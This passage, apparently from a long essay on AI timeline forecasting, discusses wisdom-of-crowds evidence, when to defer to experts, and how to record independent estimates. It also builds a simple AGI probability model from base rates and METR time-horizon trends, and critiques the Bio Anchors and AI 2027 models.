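Now suppose each forecaster moves halfway toward that average, to 2031.5 and 2036.5. Their squared errors now average 7.25, and the variance of their forecasts is 6.25. Each forecaster is closer to the truth, but the group's average is still 2034. If they had instead moved halfway toward a famous forecast of 2027, to 2028 and 2033, the group's average would have been off by 4.5 years.

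The best field evidence comes from Estimize, a website where financial analysts, students and others forecast company earnings. In an experiment reported in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (Da and Huang, 2019), the website hid other users' current forecasts from randomly chosen users until they had entered their own. These "blind" users could still see past earnings and the average forecast of Wall Street analysts. The researchers paired each blind forecast with one made within 24 hours of it by a different user who had also seen other users' forecasts.

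Users who saw other people's forecasts had an average error about 0.2 cents per share smaller than users who didn't, a slight improvement given that users' past errors had averaged about 11 cents. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to actual earnings than the average of the others for 62 of 103 announcements. If the two averages were equally accurate, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about 2% of the time.

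In a pilot covering 13 companies, Da and Huang also let blind users revise their forecasts immediately after seeing everyone else's. The average of the original forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revised ones for ten companies and less accurate for two. The original forecasts had larger individual errors for ten of the 13 companies, but they did better as a group because they were more varied. The differences between the two averages were small. For Facebook, the original average missed by 2.27 cents per share and the revised average by 2.36.

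Because of the experiment's results, Estimize began hiding other people's forecasts from all users in November 2015 until they had submitted their own. Its average forecast had beaten Wall Street's about 57% of the time before the experiment, and beat it about 64% of the time in the year after the change. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because other things may have changed between the two periods.

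Da and Huang also found that the users whose forecasts other people viewed most often were no more accurate than the rest, but the group's final forecast still moved in their direction. When these users were wrong early on, later forecasts didn't cancel out the error. Da and Huang add that overconfident users can improve a group's average, because they give more weight to their own information. But their overconfidence still hurts anyone who acts on one of their individual forecasts.

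Hiding other people's forecasts isn't always best. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When most first estimates were low and a few were extremely high, groups tended to be more accurate if some members had more influence than others, but unequal influence made groups less accurate when first estimates were spread more evenly.

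AI timelines resemble the first case, because a few people give very distant dates. But Almaatouq and colleagues measured each group by its average, which extreme answers can distort. If five people expect to wait 3, 5, 8, 12 and 100 years, their average is 25.6 years and their median is 8. A group that took the median would probably get much of the same benefit without anyone seeing the other forecasts first.

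### Whether to write down a number first

People who have formed their own estimate often cling to it. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in twenty foods. Half of them gave an estimate, saw five estimates by other people and then gave a final answer. The other half saw six estimates by other people but did not know which food they were for.

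The students who knew what the food was kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Their final answers missed by an average of 76.2 calories, down from 91.2 for their first estimates. The students who didn't know what the food was missed by only 66.0. They had no opinion of their own to favor, so they weighted the six estimates more equally. They were also less confident, at 47% compared with 56%.

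This is a weaker argument against estimating first than it looks, because Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel got almost exactly the same result in a second study, of 89 people, in which they did not ask anyone for a first estimate. The people who knew the food missed by 76.0 calories and the others by 66.1. Knowing the food seems to have been enough for people to form a private number and favour estimates close to it. Forecasters always know what the AI timeline question is, so one who declines to write down a first estimate will probably still have one in mind.

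Both groups would have done better by simply averaging the estimates they had. In the first study, the average of the six estimates available to each student was off by only about 55 calories. The students who knew the food also had six estimates, including their own, but did only about as well as an average of two. A forecaster can avoid much of this loss of accuracy by choosing the weights in advance and calculating the average instead of adjusting by feel.

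The calorie estimates also show that people's errors can be correlated even when they don't copy each other. Averaging six estimates reduced the typical error from 91.2 to 55.2. If the errors roughly followed a bell curve, averaging about 2.7 independent estimates, or (91.2/55.2)², would have reduced the error as much. That implies a correlation of about 0.24 between people's errors. These people presumably shared some mistaken ideas about food, and AI forecasters who have never met may likewise share mistaken ideas about AI.

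In five studies published in 2015, Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick compared people who formed an estimate before receiving advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw the advice first were less likely to end up close to it, contrary to what anchoring theory would suggest. They tended to judge the advice more harshly and look for reasons to move away from it. A person who reads "2030" before thinking about the question might drift toward it, or might conclude too quickly that it is too early.

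People may also cling to their own estimates because they know their own reasons and can't see anybody else's, which would make it sensible to discount a bare number. But *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* describes an experiment by Soll and Albert Mannes that counts against this explanation. People favoured their own estimates just as much when they could no longer see the information they had based them on. Answering from someone else's perspective also seems to help. In experiments by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), people who did this weighed the available opinions more equally and gave more accurate estimates.

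The better reason for forecasters to write down their own number first is to have a record, since none of this shows that doing so will make their final forecast more accurate. A forecaster who wrote "2038" on Monday and says "2031" on Friday can see that their estimate moved by seven years and ask which arguments changed it. Without the note, they may come to believe that they always expected 2031. The note also gives other people a forecast made without reading theirs.

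### Whether a non-expert needs an opinion

Some people think that most readers should skip forming their own estimate and adopt the view of someone better informed. Gregory Lewis defended the philosophical version of this position, called epistemic modesty, at length in 2017. On this view, people shouldn't give their own opinion extra weight merely because it is theirs. If a stranger who compared everyone's knowledge and track record would give a beginner's opinion very little weight, the beginner should do the same.

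The mathematics supports this view more strongly than many people would expect. Suppose a reader's error has a standard deviation of s years, an expert's error has a standard deviation of e years, and the two errors have a correlation of r. Neither person tends to be too early or too late. The most accurate weighted average gives the reader's own estimate a weight of

w = (e² − r·s·e) / (s² + e² − 2r·s·e)

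Suppose the reader's errors have a standard deviation of 12 years and the expert's have one of 6. If their errors are uncorrelated, the best weighted average gives the reader's own estimate a weight of 20%, which reduces the standard deviation only from 6 years to about 5.4. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is zero, so the reader's estimate adds nothing to the forecast, however carefully they made it. The correlation may well be that high for a beginner who has learned mostly from that expert's writing.

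It is hard to know who the expert is and how accurate they are. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, describes one person's attempt to do so. The writer reasoned that people such as Kokotajlo and Cotra were smarter, better informed and far more practised, so there was little chance of improving on their views. But the writer couldn't tell which of them to follow, and half-seriously considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around the result.

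Choosing one expert's forecast at random would be worse than averaging the forecasts. By the diversity prediction theorem, the squared error of the average forecast is lower than the expected squared error of a randomly chosen one by exactly the variance between the forecasts. If two experts forecast 2029 and 2039 and the arrival is in 2035, choosing at random gives an expected squared error of 26 and averaging gives 1. Experts' disagreement is therefore a reason to combine their views, and someone can defer to the combined view without choosing a favourite.

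The LessWrong post eventually rejects blind deference on other grounds. One is that "There exists no neutral deferring", because choosing superforecasters, company leaders or the typical machine learning professor already involves a judgment about what makes someone worth following. Another is that people who don't know why they believe a date can't update it when something happens, and have to wait for their chosen expert to speak. The post also argues that surveys and prediction markets lose their value if the participants are all copying each other. From worst to best, it ranks blind deference to bad sources, blind deference to better sources, deliberate deference, and developing good judgment about the underlying questions.

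Deferring well takes some knowledge of the subject. Fame is a poor substitute for that knowledge, as the much-viewed Estimize users showed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* suggests that a post in which Yudkowsky expressed near-certainty that everyone would soon die had a large effect on readers, although it contained few substantial arguments, and that a similar post by someone else would have had much less impact.

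The LessWrong post does not show, however, that a non-expert's own number deserves much weight. Neither the post nor Clarke proposes forming a timeline without reading anyone else's work, which would mean learning machine learning from scratch and ignoring every existing forecast. Clarke only wants people who lack the time to form their own view to be clear about whom they are following. Someone choosing a career or a donation can reasonably rely mostly on better-informed people. Spending some time on the arguments will still help them choose those people well and notice when two of them hold views that aren't independent.

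Suppose a community averages the forecasts of twenty amateurs, each with an error whose standard deviation is 12 years. If their errors are unrelated, the error of the average has a standard deviation of about 2.7 years, better than the expert's 6. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the twenty forecasts are equivalent to only 1.9 independent ones, and the standard deviation is about 8.7 years, worse than the expert's. Amateurs' first estimates are therefore valuable to a community only if the amateurs are wrong in different ways. If they all adopt the expert's date, averaging their forecasts adds nothing to the expert's.

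On Estimize, looking at other forecasts made individuals slightly more accurate but the group somewhat less accurate, so a person's interests can conflict with the group's. A community can resolve this conflict by collecting a private estimate from each person before showing them anything.

In the Delphi method, which RAND Corporation researchers developed in the mid-twentieth century, participants answer anonymously before seeing a summary of the group's answers and often its reasons, and then revise their own. Metaculus applies the same idea when it hides the community's forecast on a new question for an initial period, as does Estimize when it asks for a blind forecast first.

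One round of revision may be enough. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes a guessing game in which players saw the answers of the others in their group of six. Their median error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first exchange, but only to 9.8 after the second. Further rounds can also make a group look more certain than it should. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* points out that people who learn each other's answers may cluster more tightly around a value that is far from the truth. The organisers should therefore keep the first-round answers and publish their spread alongside the final result.

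### Recording two estimates

One person can follow the same procedure by making two estimates, one before and one after considering other people's dates. For the first, they define the milestone, write down their probability that it will arrive by each of several dates, and list their main reasons. A simple model can supply the probabilities. They should also note any forecasts they already remember, such as "AI 2027" or a friend's median, because few people interested in AI can make a blind estimate. The note will help them judge later how independent their estimate was.

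Next, they read other people's reasons while avoiding their dates where possible. If they learn that a shortage of electricity could delay new data centres, or that AI is already speeding up AI research, they can change their estimate and still call it an independent impression. Nobody appears to have tested this order of reading on AI timelines. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* offers some indirect support. It cites a study in which advice influenced people less while they were still generating hypotheses than when they were testing them and forming a judgment.

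When asking a colleague for an estimate, the forecaster should leave out their own. *New article in OBHDP (December 18th, 2024)* (2024), a summary of research from a journal of organisational behaviour, reports that people who include their own estimate in a request for advice make a better impression but reach less accurate final decisions. People who wanted to look capable were more likely to include one, while those who wanted to avoid influencing their adviser left it out.

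Forecasters can protect their readers in the same way. Eli Lifland, writing as elifland on LessWrong, invited readers to predict the benchmark scores of a future OpenAI model. He kept his own predictions out of the post and put them in a separate spreadsheet "in order to avoid anchoring". Greenblatt states probabilities close to the view he held before deferring, for a similar purpose.

Only after this does the forecaster look up other people's probabilities. They group the forecasts that share a source, decide how much weight each group deserves, and calculate a weighted average for each date. Suppose they are forecasting AI that can do 90% of fully remote jobs. They find two commentators who both rely on the same published model, and a survey of researchers. The invented figures below compare counting the model once with counting each commentator as a separate source:

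| By the end of | Own estimate | Published model | Researcher survey | Average, model counted once | Average, model counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 12% | 45% | 5% | 21% | 27% |
| 2035 | 40% | 70% | 20% | 43% | 50% |
| 2040 | 58% | 80% | 35% | 58% | 63% |
| 2050 | 78% | 90% | 55% | 74% | 78% |

Counting the model once moves the forecaster's median only slightly, from about 2038 to about 2037. The rest of the distribution changes more. The chance of arrival by 2030 rises from 12% to 21%, and the chance of no arrival by 2050 rises from 22% to 26%. Someone who recorded only medians would think the other forecasts had made almost no difference. Counting the model twice would have moved the median to 2035 without any new evidence.

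Equal weights are only a starting point, and a beginner may have good reason to give their own column much less than a third. They should choose the weights before calculating the average, so that they can't adjust the weights to match the date they first had in mind.

The forecaster then saves both distributions and says which one they are reporting and whose views it relies on. Clarke regards even "I don't have independent views and I honestly don't know who to defer to" as a clear answer. The forecaster in the example could say that their own median is 2038, and that an equally weighted average of their view, the published model and the researcher survey gives 2037. A listener who already relies on that model will then know not to count it again.

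## Building a simple timeline model

A small model helps forecasters estimate their own probabilities because every input is visible and anyone can change it. The example below defines a milestone, takes a base rate, extrapolates a trend, allows for what the trend leaves out, and mixes the results. Its inputs are illustrative, not a recommended forecast.

### Milestone and date

Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) defines AGI as a computer program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. The example is an estimate, made in late November 2026, of the probability that such a program will exist by the end of 2030. The definition excludes physical work but covers far more than software engineering, which matters later because the best-known trend comes mostly from software tasks.

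### A base rate

A base rate is a probability taken from how often something has happened before. Nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since the field began with a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so the only record is a run of failures. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes how Davidson's method models this history as a sequence of trials, any of which could have produced AGI.

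If each year is a trial, the forecaster needs a starting belief about the chance of success per year. The Beta(1,b) distribution is a convenient choice. It amounts to having seen one success and b failures before the first trial, so the chance of success in the first year is 1/(1 + b). The chance of failure is b/(b + 1) in the first year, (b + 1)/(b + 2) in the second, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, almost everything cancels, leaving b/(b + N) for N failures in a row. After N years of failure, the chance of success within n more years is therefore

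n / (b + N + n)

With b = 1 and N = 70, this gives 10/81, or about 12%, for the next ten years and 4/75, or about 5%, for the next four. Setting b to 1 is known as Laplace's rule of succession. It implies that the researchers of 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, and Davidson found severe problems with using it for AGI. Larger values of b start from a more believable chance:

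| b | Chance in the first year | Next 4 years, counting from 1956 | Next 4 years, counting from 2012 | Next 10 years, counting from 1956 | Next 10 years, counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 5.3% | 21% | 12% | 40% |
| 9 | 1 in 10 | 4.8% | 15% | 11% | 30% |
| 99 | 1 in 100 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 299 | 1 in 300 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Someone might count from 2012 because neural networks, the basis of today's AI, began succeeding regularly around then. This quadruples the four-year figure if b is 1, as it might be for a forecaster who initially thought AGI might be easy, but hardly changes it if b is 299.

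Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors* (2021) gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. This is lower than Laplace's rule suggests. In the yearly formula, 20% corresponds to a b of about 250, 5% to about 1,400, and 35% to about 80. With b in that range, the chance of AGI arriving in the next four years would be between 0.3% and 2.6%.

Davidson also treats the definition of a trial as an input, so a forecaster could count units of research effort instead of years. Suppose the world does as much AI research in the next four years as in all the years before. Then n equals N, and the formula gives nearly half if b is small, or a third if b equals N. Changing what counts as a trial can matter more than changing b or the start year.

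The example keeps to calendar years and uses 5%. This is high by that method, since even b = 0 would give only 5.4% with a 1956 start.

### Extrapolating a trend

METR's time horizon provides a trend that anyone can extend with a little arithmetic. The 80% horizon is the task length, in skilled human time, at which a curve fitted to a model's results falls to 80% success. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

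months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

In April 2026 the longest 80% horizon was about 3 hours. Reaching a working month (about 167 hours) would take 5.8 doublings, and reaching a working year (about 2,000 hours) would take 9.4. These milestones would be 1.9 and 3.1 years away if the horizon doubles every four months, or 3.4 and 5.5 years away if it doubles every seven. The resulting dates range from March 2028 to autumn 2031.

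METR published newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week refers to METR's usual 50% horizon, that horizon is about 40 hours. The example assumes the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, or 8 hours, though that ratio has varied between models.

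| Target at 80% success | Doublings from 8 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 4.4 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.0 | April 2029 | July 2031 |

The dates are nearly the same as those calculated from April's figure. Using the 50% horizon would have given earlier dates, from July 2027 to March 2030. METR (2026) says that extending its original trend put a one-month 50% horizon in 2030, whereas the new starting point puts it between mid-2027 and early 2028.

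If the current horizon is off by a factor of two, the forecast date shifts by only one doubling time, and METR's error bars have usually been about that wide in each direction. For Claude Opus 4.5, though, the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is 3.5 doublings, or between one and two years of progress. Long horizons are hard to measure because long tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, only 31 of them took people an estimated eight hours or more.

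An error in the doubling time is worse, because it affects every remaining doubling. METR's long-run figure of six to seven months is an average that includes slower years, while using 3.6 months means assuming that the recent pace will last. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined. It found none on the fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

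The measure may also make progress look faster in some periods than in others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (William Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while models' horizons were growing from 2 to 30 minutes would be too short for horizons of hours or months.

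The same formula works for other trends. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, applied it to how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because they found it easier to say what speed-up would correspond to an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's inputs, it gave May 2028.

### What the trend leaves out

The trend gives a date for reaching a particular time horizon, but the forecaster still has to decide which horizon corresponds to AGI. Lifland and his co-authors say it is unclear which horizon corresponds even to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one in April 2026 because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At the doubling times used here, that one judgment makes an extrapolated date six to eleven months earlier.

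Work outside software may need many more doublings. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, but were growing at similar rates. Closing such a gap takes 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, which adds one and a half to four years. Self-driving was improving more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

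METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they have clear success criteria and need little background knowledge, so the human times are closer to a new hire's than an experienced employee's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

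A forecaster can allow for this by starting the trend from a horizon estimated from real work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with figures OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI at the start of September 2026. From there, reaching a working month takes 9.7 doublings, and reaching a working year takes 13.3. The four dates become July 2029, August 2030, April 2032 and June 2034.

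The 12-minute figure could be too low. METR points out in its note on limitations that if 2% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would be zero. Similarly, if a fifth of the tasks people gave to AI at work were impossible, the 80% horizon would be close to zero however capable the model. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict, which is a reason to give the seven-month doubling time more weight in this version.

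AI's contribution to AI research could speed up either version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises an investigation at Anthropic by METR, which found that progress there had been about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

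A forecaster who uses the 3.6-month doubling time should add only further acceleration, because recent measurements already include this one. If each doubling takes g times as long as the one before, k doublings take T(1 − g^k)/(1 − g) months, where T is the length of the first. Going from 12 minutes to a working year takes 7.8 years at a steady seven months per doubling. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, it takes 4.4 years, and if each is 10% longer, 14.9 years. METR's note gives a similar example from the AI Futures Project's model, where changing one such parameter can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

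The supply of computing power limits how far this acceleration can go. Cotra estimates that researchers must work roughly ten times as fast to double the overall pace, because progress also depends on more computing power for training and experiments. Suppose extra computing power supplies a third of normal progress, and the rest grows with the square root of researchers' speed. Working ten times as fast then multiplies the overall pace by 1/3 + 2/3 × √10, or 2.4. Doubling researchers' speed again, to twenty times, raises the multiple to 3.3, a gain of only about a third, even before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concludes that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later.

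Governments or companies might also slow AI down on purpose. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) still assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but a forecast of the actual date has to allow for one. The example allows a one-in-fifteen chance that a slowdown or a shortage of computing power delays AGI beyond 2030 when it would otherwise have arrived by then. It leaves out further acceleration, so its dates are later than they would be with acceleration included.

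### Mixing the results

The forecaster now has a base rate and two versions of the trend, and can turn each version's four dates into a probability.

In the benchmark version, three of the four dates fall before the end of 2030. Weighting the dates equally gives a 75% chance, which the one-in-fifteen risk of delay reduces to 70%. In the real-work version, only the two dates with the fast doubling time fall before then, so the chance equals the weight on that doubling time. That weight is one-third in this example, which gives about 30% after the same reduction.

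Next, the forecaster decides how much to trust each model. With weights of 0.5 for the benchmark trend, 0.3 for the base rate and 0.2 for the real-work trend, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is

0.5 × 70% + 0.3 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% ≈ 43%

Nothing in the evidence dictates those weights. They stand for the forecaster's belief that each model is the right way to look at the question, so the next step is to see how much the answer depends on them and on the other inputs. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of sensitivity analysis for influential published models, and it takes only a few minutes for a small one. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others alone:

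| Input changed | Lower answer | Higher answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 25% (certainly 7 months) | 67% (certainly 3.6 months) |
| Weights on benchmark trend, base rate and real-work trend | 23% (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 56% (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) |
| Target horizon | 31% (certainly a working year) | 54% (certainly a working month) |
| Chance of a slowdown or shortage | 35% (one in four) | 46% (none) |
| Base rate | 41% (1%) | 47% (21%) |

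The doubling time affects the answer most, partly because both versions of the trend use it. A forecaster with a spare afternoon should spend it on the doubling time, or on how far to trust the benchmark trend, rather than on the base rate.

Using only four dates is crude. If the doubling time and the number of doublings each follow a lognormal curve, with the example's values one standard deviation either side of the median, the benchmark version's 75% becomes 87%. The final answer would rise from 43% to about 48%. That change is small compared with the effects of the doubling time and the weights, so a more elaborate calculation would resolve little of the uncertainty.

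The base rate matters far more for the rest of the distribution. Repeating the calculation for other years gives a median of July 2031 and a 10% chance by March 2028. By mid-2034 both trends have reached all their targets and, unless a slowdown is still in force, contribute their full combined weight of 0.7. The base rate has the other 0.3, and it rises so slowly that the mixture doesn't reach 90% until about 2168. If the base rate's weight falls to 0.1 and the benchmark trend's rises to 0.7, the 90% date moves to June 2034. The forecaster's 80% interval could therefore end in either 2034 or the next century, depending on how likely they think it is that both trends are a poor guide to AGI.

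### Evidence on breaking a question into parts

Experiments suggest that breaking up a question helps when people know the parts better than the whole. Scott Armstrong and colleagues found in 1975 that people estimated unfamiliar quantities more accurately by estimating several components and combining them. In 1994 Donald MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and ran new experiments with 280 people. They found that the method improved estimates of very large, very uncertain numbers but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse.

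AI timelines meet only part of that condition, because people are very unsure of the date but also unsure of some of the parts. A forecaster can look up the current horizon and the recent doubling time, so their estimate of the trend is probably better than a guess. But the horizon that corresponds to AGI is unknown, and splitting the question doesn't make it easier to judge.

Errors in the parts can also add up. In the benchmark version, the logarithms of the doubling time and the number of doublings have standard deviations of about 0.33 and 0.30. If the errors are independent, these combine to 0.45. If an optimist tends to pick both a short doubling time and a low target, the combined standard deviation could be as high as 0.63.

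The method doesn't seem to fix overly narrow ranges either. Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Thomas Mullin tested it in 1993 on full probability distributions and found no clear improvement in accuracy or calibration.

People are also poor at noticing what a breakdown leaves out. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. When the diagram omitted several major causes, people should have raised the share for "all other problems" to about 47%, judging by the answers of those who saw the full diagram, but they raised it to only 14%. A timeline model that omits a war or a collapse in investment may likewise seem complete to its author.

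Adding more branches can also distort the estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that people attributed 58% of deaths to natural causes when asked directly. When asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, they gave estimates totaling 73%. A forecaster who lists many separate routes to AGI and adds up their chances may likewise overestimate the total.

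Listing obstacles can make AGI seem too unlikely. If AGI requires clearing six obstacles and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance, the product is only 12%. But progress on one obstacle often makes the next easier. If the first has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are cleared, the product is 41%. The forecaster must therefore estimate each probability on the assumption that the earlier obstacles have been cleared.

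A forecaster can guard against these errors by also answering the whole question directly, before running the model. If their direct answer for 2030 was 15% and the model gives 43%, they can check the inputs for one they don't believe. Perhaps they doubt that a working year at 80% success would amount to AGI, in which case they should give the benchmark trend less weight. If they can't find an input they doubt, they may need to change their direct answer.

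## How published timeline models can mislead

Published timeline models are usually much larger than the one above, and most readers see only the resulting date and a chart. That date may depend almost entirely on one or two inputs that the author guessed. If the author already had an answer in mind, the model may just make that answer look more impressive. Even an unbiased guess can give false precision, because the spread of simulated dates covers only the uncertainty the author put in. These problems have affected models with late dates, models with early dates and one that gave AGI almost no chance.

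### Bio Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors, known as Bio Anchors, calculated a date for transformative AI in four steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra weighted several reference points from biology, ranging from one human lifetime of learning to the whole of animal evolution.
2. Reduce that requirement over time as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
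3. Project how much computation the largest training run could afford, given rising budgets and cheaper chips.
4. Find the year when the affordable amount reaches the required amount, and repeat this across the range of possible requirements to get a distribution.

The Bio Anchors report's median estimate was around 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander concludes that most of the report's assumptions held up but its date was about twenty years too late, mainly because it got one growth rate wrong.

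Alexander relies on John Crox's 2025 check of Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had expected "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They were close on spending and chip prices, but they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was 200%.

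A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁵, which is twelve factors of ten more. If effective compute grows g times a year, the wait is 12 / log₁₀(g) years:

| Growth rates used | Effective compute per year | Wait from mid-2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson expected | × 3.6 | 21.6 years | 2042 |
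| Only algorithmic progress corrected | × 8.3 | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Everything except algorithmic progress corrected | × 4.7 | 17.9 years | 2038 |
| All corrected | × 10.7 | 11.7 years | 2032 |

Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because some biological reference points required far more than 10³⁵ operations, and because growth in the full model eventually slows. Davidson's version gave 2030 when Crox put the newer growth rates into it.

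The strangest parts of the report affected the forecast much less. Critics objected to the evolution estimate, which tried to count the computation in every animal brain that ever existed and treated all animals except nematode worms as negligible. But at the growth rate Cotra expected, making the computing requirement ten times larger delays the forecast date by only 1.8 years. Alexander notes that the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancelled out, so removing them would hardly have changed the date.

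Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress, the input that failed, was the one of the model's four main components "I have spent the least time thinking about". The main source was a single study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra called such figures "anchoring points" and lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years, reasoning that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than progress on a narrow test. In fact, the computation that leading AI systems need for a given level of performance has been halving about every seven and a half months.

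The figure from the image study was informative and a reasonable starting point, but it came from an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the improvements. Alexander reports that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Dropping Cotra's adjustment would have helped only a little, because the simplified calculation gives 2038 with a 16-month halving time.

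The model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that it used single values for important growth rates when it should have used distributions. The blogger nostalgebraist had noticed that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave algorithmic progress as an example. But nostalgebraist mainly criticised the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that assumption has not turned out to be the problem.

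Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the whole approach. He expected researchers to find new methods well before 2050 that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such methods by 2026, although Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date.

In a later exchange, Kokotajlo recalled changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet to values he thought more accurate and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, Kokotajlo might as well "admit that the intuition comes first" and that the parameters follow. Kokotajlo thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people in general tend to fit models to their intuitions.

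Neither of them can settle this from memory, but a dated estimate from before Kokotajlo opened the spreadsheet might have settled it. Yudkowsky is right that the method alone doesn't determine a date, but most of the disputed inputs are growth rates that people can measure, and the measured values give a date near 2030. That result is better evidence for the method than Kokotajlo's recollection, although Crox did the calculation in 2025, when 2030 was already a popular forecast.

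### The AI 2027 timelines model

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, came with a timelines model. The model forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, roughly an AI that could take over AI researchers' coding and do it much faster and at lower cost. In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, went through the code and published a long critique.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly a 40–45% probability to a "superexponential" curve, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. On that curve, k doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^k) / 0.1 months. Because 0.9^k shrinks toward zero as k grows, even infinitely many doublings take only 45 months.

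The starting point and the target therefore hardly matter. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought it would need one and a half months. In working hours, the two curves give these waits:

| Starting horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
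| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 billionths of a second | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

The last row comes from a test by a Reddit user, who ran the team's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the other simulations used slower curves.

titotal found it especially odd that the model treated so influential a number as certain. Every superexponential simulation used exactly 10%. METR's data couldn't supply the number either. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the eleven available measurements, each with three adjustable parameters, and both matched almost equally well. One predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030, the other a horizon of a few months.

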